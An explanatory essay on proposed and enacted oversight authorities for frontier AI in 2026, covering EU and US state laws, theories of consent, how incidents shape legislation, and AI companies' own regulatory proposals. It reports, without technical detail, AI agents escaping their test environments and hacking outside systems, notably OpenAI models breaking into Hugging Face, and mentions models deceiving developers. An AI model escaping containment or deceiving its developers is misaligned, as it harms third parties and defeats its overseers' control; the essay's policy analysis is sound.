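# Who proposes new oversight authorities over frontier AI, and why people consent to them

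## What an oversight authority is and what counts as consenting to one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, and more often in 2026, legislators, officials, campaigners and some of the companies that build these systems have proposed public bodies to oversee their development. An oversight authority is a body with legal power to demand information from AI developers, inspect them, license them, or order them to stop or change something. By December 2026 the European Union had such a body in operation, and California, New York and Illinois had passed laws with weaker powers. Supporters of a new authority usually claim that people want it. Whether that is true depends on which people and which power they mean, and people debating AI oversight are often vague about both.

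Courts can't apply the phrase "most capable", so lawmakers use measurable substitutes. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither threshold measures what a model can do, so a developer that found a way to train with less computation could build a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. But the thresholds let a company work out in advance whether the law covers it, which a test of "dangerousness" would not.

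### Five powers, from asking to forbidding

The mildest power is to demand information, since companies can keep operating while they answer. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that make fake nude images of real people (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

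An authority that can inspect a company doesn't have to rely on what the company tells it. A food-safety officer, for example, can walk into a restaurant's kitchen and open the fridge. An audit is a weaker form of inspection in which an outsider checks the records, as the accountants a listed company pays do every year.

Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until an authority permits it. In December 2022, New York's Department of Financial Services told banks to get its approval before they entered the cryptocurrency business, according to GRIP's *New York regulator says banks must seek prior approval*. A stop order halts an activity that was lawful until the authority intervened. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which it had certified, after two crashes. Prohibition, the strongest power, applies to everybody, and nobody can apply for permission.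 The EU's ban on asbestos is an example.

This ranking by strength is rough. A licensing authority can delay a company by not processing its application, whereas an authority that issues stop orders has to act and then defend its decision, so a developer with a release date might well fear a slow licence more than a stop order.

### The law in force in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act gives the Commission, acting through an AI Office, powers over what the Act calls general-purpose models. Those powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission request documents and information, but it must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. *Article 93*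 (European Commission) comes nearest to a stop order, because it lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A recall would still fall short of a full stop order, because it takes a model off the European market but leaves the developer free to train the next one or keep using the recalled one in its own offices abroad. The Act also exempts research activities, which matters because the incidents now worrying EU officials happened during testing, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

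So far the Commission has publicly used only the weakest of these powers, which is to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time it had publicly raised recall in connection with actual incidents. According to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that her staff had learned of some incidents from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates these questions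 to October instead, and reports from unnamed sources that formal proceedings are coming, perhaps not before January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The AI Act does not forbid anyone to build a frontier model as such, though it does contain prohibitions. Since 2 December, for example, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

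In the United States, the states have acted first. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The date of the Illinois audits comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Distinctive duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
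| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report them within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Independent audit of compliance, from 1 January 2028 |

All three also oblige large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company finds and reduces severe risks. These laws are mostly about information. Illinois adds the audit, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a duty on the developer to retain the auditor, which makes the auditor more like the accountant than the food-safety officer. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must sign up by 1 January. Registration is a little like licensing, except that no official has to approve the model. New York also requires a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models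 (National Law Review; Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), which extends the law to models the public has never seen.

Congress has passed no statute dedicated to frontier AI, though bills are pending. Three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive one would pass within a year, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds no obligations on private parties in it. The federal government does license exports of advanced AI chips, but those licences cover who may buy the chips, not what an American company may build with them. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department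 had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Delegation

Legislators can't test models or read incident reports as they come in, so they delegate, which means they transfer decisions they are entitled to make to an agent who makes them on their behalf. New York did this with its RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first text in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, grants broad rulemaking and enforcement authority to the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department will therefore supply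 part of the missing detail, and it has already set the quarterly deadline for risk summaries by guidance.

The rulemaking power goes to a new office inside New York's bank regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and that office will work with a centre at Binghamton University to review the companies' safety frameworks. A New Yorker who approves of RAISE has therefore indirectly approved of judgments by people she will probably never hear of. Legislatures also tend to give this work to existing agencies, as New York did. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The two agencies would probably interpret the same incident report differently.

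### Three ways of agreeing

Express consent is agreement in words or by vote. A patient signs a form before surgery.

Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. Someone who orders dinner in a restaurant has agreed to pay for it, even if nobody mentioned money. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept selling its model in Europe after 2 August has accepted the AI Office's powers. The inference is stronger when the person or company could realistically have refused. John Locke based much of political authority on tacit consent, and David Hume replied that most people had never given it and had no way to leave.

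Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to if someone asked them. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious stranger, because nearly anyone in that state would want the operation. Arguments for emergency powers over AI often take this form, and they are easy to skew, since whoever poses the question also picks the facts. Most people would presumably say yes if asked whether officials should be able to halt a model that is about to help someone make a pathogen. Many would hesitate if asked whether officials from a party they detest should be able to switch off the software their employer runs on, even though both questions could describe the same clause in a statute.

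### Whose agreement

Reports that "there is support" for AI oversight run together at least four parties.

Legislatures give the clearest consent because they hold recorded votes on a specific text. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Airia. However, in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The senators refused to block state AI laws, but that did not mean they endorsed any particular action a state might take.

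Complying with a law is different from agreeing to it. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked the governor for a veto, and the law also binds the companies that opposed it. It is also not obvious why a company complies. New York's top fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, at most 0.6% of yearly revenue for a developer just large enough to fall under the heavier duties. A company that registers when facing a fine of that size may approve of the law, not care much, or fear that Congress would write something worse. The clearest case of express consent is the White House accord of 29 September, in which the leaders of six technology companies signed up to internal controls and audits, but the accord is voluntary and gives no authority any power over them. Arnold & Porter add that such promises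 can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct for companies that never signed.

The public expresses its views through polls and elections. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This strongly suggests that people care, but the result combines fear of runaway software with annoyance at nearby data centers. The question also didn't mention licences, inspections or stop orders, so we can't tell from it which of these voters would accept.

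New oversight authorities also affect people in other countries, whose consent nobody seeks. The EU's rules bind any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, according to European Commission guidance, and a change that a company makes to comply may also reach its users in Brazil or Kenya. Risks cross borders too. Virkkunen asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how many of the incidents had occurred in Europe, and Europeans can't vote in California or New York. British users depend heavily on authorities that they can't elect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a country with deep expertise that had not yet regulated the development of frontier AI, and that lacked both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

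### Consent, legitimacy and putting up with it

Legitimacy is a power's rightfulness, or the general belief that it is rightful. A power can be legitimate without everyone's consent. Five Illinois senators voted against SB 315. It will still apply in their districts, and few people would call that illegitimate, because the legislature followed a procedure that even the losers accept. A power can also be illegitimate even though many people want it, if its holder has no right to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as writing that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state AI laws. He was objecting to the Trump administration's attempts to override them by executive order and agency statement. If he is right about the law, those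 attempts would be illegitimate even if every developer in the country supported them.

Acquiescence is going along with an authority because the consequences of refusing are too severe. A developer that dislikes the AI Act can leave the European market, but that is hardly an option for a large company, so staying is weak evidence of consent. One rough test is to ask what the party would do if refusing had few consequences. If a requirement to publish safety frameworks were repealed, for example, whether a company kept publishing its own would suggest whether it believed in them or had only acquiesced. The test is harder to run on citizens, because they rarely get to live without an authority once it exists.

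Consent can be free and express but still poor if the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. A surgeon can list the side effects of an operation because thousands of people have had it. AI oversight has hardly any record to draw on. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, and New York's law has yet to take effect. Ritchie and colleagues ask how anyone can decide what needs doing about AI when so little of its future is visible. We know as little about the future of the authorities that would do it, or about the people who would run them in ten years, so it is hard to see how anyone can sensibly agree to a power whose misuse they cannot yet picture.

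## How incidents turn existing plans into proposals

Legislatures often create protective powers soon after something goes wrong. In many cases, somebody had drafted much of the legislation years earlier, for other reasons, and was waiting for a chance to pass it.

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, gave the best-known account of this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He carried out 247 interviews in and around the US federal government between 1976 and 1979, mostly about health and transport, to find out why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. He concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately. Officials learn about problems from statistics, complaints and accidents. Civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on solutions, often for years and without a particular problem in mind. Politics shifts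 with elections and the public mood. Occasionally all three line up, and for a short time somebody with a favourite solution can attach it to a current problem. Supporters of urban rail, for example, offered it first as a way to reduce traffic jams, then air pollution, and then dependence on oil. Kingdon thought accidents mattered mainly when they confirmed a worry that people already had.

Thomas Birkland studied the accidents more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. For earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, he measured news coverage and congressional testimony, and categorized what witnesses discussed.

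Oil spills fit Kingdon's account well. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for them when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Hurricanes changed almost nothing in federal policy on preventing damage, because witnesses at the hearings talked mostly about slow relief payments. Engineers and seismologists brought Congress proposals about buildings after earthquakes, but no similar group of experts pressed Congress after hurricanes. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew a lot of attention but mostly hardened existing positions, since opponents saw proof of danger and the industry pointed out that the containment had held. Birkland measured attention and argument, so we can't judge from his results whether the laws that followed a disaster were any good.

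### Two drug laws

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No rule required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

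Reformers had had a bill before Congress since June 1933. It extended federal control to cosmetics and medical devices, tightened labelling rules and gave the FDA more power against false claims, but it would not have made Massengill test its drug before selling it. After the deaths, the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, recommended licensing new drugs, and Congress added a section that required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. They could then sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. In this case the disaster changed the content of the law as well as its timing, although the new section had a precedent in the federal licences that makers of vaccines and serums had needed since 1902.

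Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant, most of them outside the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, and his main complaint was high prices. His bill of April 1961 would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and share their patents with competitors after three years. By June 1962 other senators had removed much of it. Then, on 15 July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

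The best-known part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove that a drug works, came from Kefauver's bill and had little to do with thalidomide. The drug worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 safety rule. But the case did expose a gap in the rules for experiments, because the manufacturer had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. Congress responded with controls on experimental drugs, including a requirement that doctors get patients' consent, with exceptions. The final law left out the patent clause, which was closest to Kefauver's original aim. The disaster seems to have helped only the parts of his plan that he could present as safety measures.

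### From the 2023 hearings to the 2026 midterms

Proposals to license frontier AI reached Congress before any dramatic accident, after the launch and sudden popularity of ChatGPT had drawn its attention. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework built around a licensing body.

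On 19 December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. The bill's findings cite expert warnings and testimony from a September 2023 hearing, and describe models that "could one day" help terrorists, but mention no incident. With two weeks of that Congress left, the bill had no realistic chance, but later bills could reuse its design. The office would have been led by an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, chosen by the President with the Senate's consent. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 includes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint.

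A proposal for containment also came months before the escapes that made the word familiar. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill that would have required developers to submit models to the Department of Energy before deployment and told the department to develop containment protocols.

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next design, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Other governments' actions seem to have prompted it. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls it "probably not a coincidence" that the draft came so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and notes that President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same week. That order set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly rejected mandatory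 licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. This draft, too, borrowed much of its content. LawAI compares its transparency and incident-reporting rules to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its system of private verifiers, which the government would license to assess developers, follows a model that Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and championed.

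On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were involved. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* recounts that the models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of the platform by themselves. This nearly fits Birkland's concept of a focusing event, except that the companies knew more than the public did for several days.

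Two bills followed on 23 July. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response to a serious AI incident. Its sponsors cited the breach when they launched the bill, but their posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before the breach was disclosed (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

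The other was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed as part of their June package. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The table shows what changed in the seven weeks between the 2 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* and the 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

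| Provision | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop orders | None in the table of contents | Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model |
| Reportable incidents | Include any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Drop that item; add actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer |
| Weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
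| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue | Revenue and spending on AI development |
| Preemption of state law | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date, but a narrower scope |

The stop orders were probably drafted before the breach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) already describes them in detail, with time limits, hearings and a route to the courts, and its file name is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission. The sponsors may instead have written quickly or heard about the breach early, but this seems less likely. According to the summary, these orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That provision fits an event in June better than the breach. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration used export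 controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

The item about a model deceiving its developer is worded almost identically to a passage in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, though it too sounds like a lesson from July. The July bill would also stop requiring developers to report a safeguard failure by itself, which is an odd change to make in response to an escape. The breach therefore probably affected how the sponsors presented the FRONTIER Act, and how many people listened, more than it affected the text. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was still asking for containment language a month later (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

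The disclosure drew attention but did not lead to votes. On 29 July, less than two weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills until September because its members couldn't agree, Buchanan reports. Obernolte says he hopes for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and calls the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September. Their bill would ban artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability), pause the most advanced development, and create a federal department to approve later systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In July, Casar had responded to the breach by asking for mandatory testing, disclosure of incidents and international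 cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The stronger remedies were also old ones. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, and federal approval had been proposed that year as licensing. By September, a ban was still unlikely to pass, but proposing one had become less eccentric now that heads of AI companies were themselves asking Congress for guardrails and the midterms were six weeks away.

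After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. This large change to a disputed clause came after a shift in power, without a new accident. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in any case, because the old Congress ends in January 2027.

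Kingdon's account fits this sequence well, but perhaps too easily, because almost any proposal has some precursor if one looks hard enough. A disaster that produced an important power nobody had sketched before would be strong evidence against the account. The 1938 safety rule comes fairly close to being such a case. The AI bills of 2026 contain no obvious equivalent so far.

### What people agree to after a scare

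The order of events matters for consent because an incident mostly persuades people that something should be done, while the details come from whoever had a draft ready. Suppose a voter reads about the Hugging Face breach and decides that Congress must act. If she then supports the FRONTIER Act, she is also supporting limits on state safety laws, which its drafters wanted before the breach, and immunity from most lawsuits for the private verifiers. She may be happy with all of it, but her alarm about an escaped model is poor evidence that she is.

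The AI Kill Switch Act generally covers only incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the breach might not have qualified for a shutdown order. Someone who backs the bill because of the Hugging Face breach could be backing a power that officials couldn't have used in response to it.

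When a law poorly matches the event that prompted it, there is less reason to believe that the public asked for that particular power. The law can still be good, though. Few people now would want to abolish the rule that drugs must work, even though it passed because of a disaster it wouldn't have prevented.

Urgency can also help, though. Few people read a bill carefully when nobody expects it to pass, and a scare can change that. In 1962 the thalidomide scare drew attention to a bill that senators had already weakened, and they had to strengthen it in public. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026. Within days of the FRONTIER Act's release, a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objected that nothing tied the limits on state law to the new federal duties, so the states would still be unable to act if a court struck down the duties. Fathom, which supports the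 bill, asked for tools that the government could use before a catastrophe was imminent.

But some of the improvement came earlier. Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the June draft. They could comment on it because Obernolte and Trahan had published it six weeks before anyone outside the companies knew of the breach. The July text also shows signs of haste, with several references to lettered subsections of its definitions, which are numbered. That mistake is harmless and easy to fix. The gap that the LessWrong post found is more serious, and critics had time to press the point largely because Congress was slow. If Congress had passed the bill in the last week of July, a later court ruling could have left California, New York and Illinois with neither their own rules nor the federal ones.

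## Proposals from the companies that would be overseen

AI companies wrote some of the plans now available to legislators. It isn't surprising that they draft proposals, since they know more about frontier models than officials do and will be subject to whatever laws pass. Their drafts may well favor their own interests.

### From a licensing agency to testing rules

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take a licence away. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and for independent audits. He added that the rules shouldn't burden small companies and researchers. Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed" European system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". "Heavy-handed" was Cruz's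 description, so the two answers don't strictly conflict, but OpenAI was clearly less keen on licences by then.

Under a new proposal that OpenAI published in early June 2026, an outside evaluator would assess models but could not block their deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper adds that policymakers would still have to build most of what the scheme needs to function. Reuters reported that on 9 September, after the summer's escapes, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules could require only that companies publish a report, so this call alone doesn't mean that OpenAI wants licensing again.

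Anthropic, by contrast, started with milder requests and moved toward stronger ones. In June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. That September, the company backed California's SB 53, although The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes it as preferring federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

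By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". His main worry was speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed out that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislatures hadn't changed pace.

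Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside that essay. The framework names four dangers, according to Quartz (2026): biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the scheme to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. The framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research costs exceed $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

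### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Evaluators who receive a finished model for a few weeks can test what it does, but they don't see how it behaved in training or how staff responded to warnings. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that some had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

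Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows AI policy, praises the pledges but thinks the companies have already fallen short of them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says they are withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. This is a normal business concern, but the secrets a company guards most closely probably include its training methods, which an evaluator would most want to see.

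The pledges also don't create any oversight authority. An embedded evaluator can't order anyone to stop, and a company that dislikes the findings can end the arrangement unless a contract or a law prevents it.

### Anthropic's draft bill, clause by clause

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

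Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the thresholds mirror California's AI laws. But California's SB 53 uses them mainly to define what a company must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene. If officials expected a cyberattack to injure 40 people and cost $900 million, they couldn't get an order to block the model.

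The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list omits AI that speeds up AI development, the fourth danger in the June framework, although Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft with dealing with it elsewhere. Harm from a nerve agent that a model helped somebody make would apparently not count either, whereas the FRONTIER Act includes chemical weapons.

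Only the Commerce Department could seek an order, and only from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the text bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim writes. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but here the department would have to prove its case without that advantage. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

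Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each company periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. The condition on payment doesn't remove the conflict, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

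There is good evidence that auditors' independence matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered by itself. Anthropic's draft has none of these protections. It doesn't even require a licence, and evaluators could certify themselves.

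Finally, the draft would override state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That covers most of SB 53, which Anthropic supported a year earlier, as well as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, but they couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin reads the clause as covering orders from state courts too. This could matter soon because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

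### Critics and defenders

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects reactions from AI safety advocates, most of whom were furious. Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, objected by quoting Anthropic's own June framework, under which Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was weaker than the framework. Both men had worked on laws that the draft would displace, so they weren't neutral, but Bores's comparison is easy to check and seems right.

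Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, and he preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also gave the best argument for its weakest parts, the limits on emergency powers. Someone who takes the danger seriously might still want those limits if they don't trust the executive branch, because a president who dislikes a particular AI company could abuse the powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it withdraw models, which stayed suspended for nearly three weeks.

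Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also wanted to prevent abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough", and said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". He also said the draft would leave the government's national security authorities and export controls in place. If the final wording confirms this, the ban on suspension by other agencies would restrict the government less than it appears to, since the administration relied on export controls in June.

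Apart from its thresholds, the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, according to Cimino. Some of the criticism was therefore overstated, including Mowshowitz's complaint that the Hugging Face breach wouldn't have met those thresholds and that any reasonable person would want it reported. The draft would also let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

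Amodei published another outline on 30 November, after the backlash and after Democrats won Congress. It would require risk assessments before both internal training and release, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a more capable model to improve future ones. The table compares it with the earlier texts, using details from Quartz, Hashim and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

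| | June framework | October draft bill | November outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a model | Government can block or reverse deployment | A judge can, if the Commerce Department asks | Training or use can be blocked if capabilities outrun safeguards |
| Evaluators | At least one, qualified and independent | Register and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
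| State law | Gives way only to a very strong federal law | Gives way on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Stays free to be stricter in most areas |

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they comply with the new rules. According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), the outline had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought it too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

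### Why a company might ask for rules

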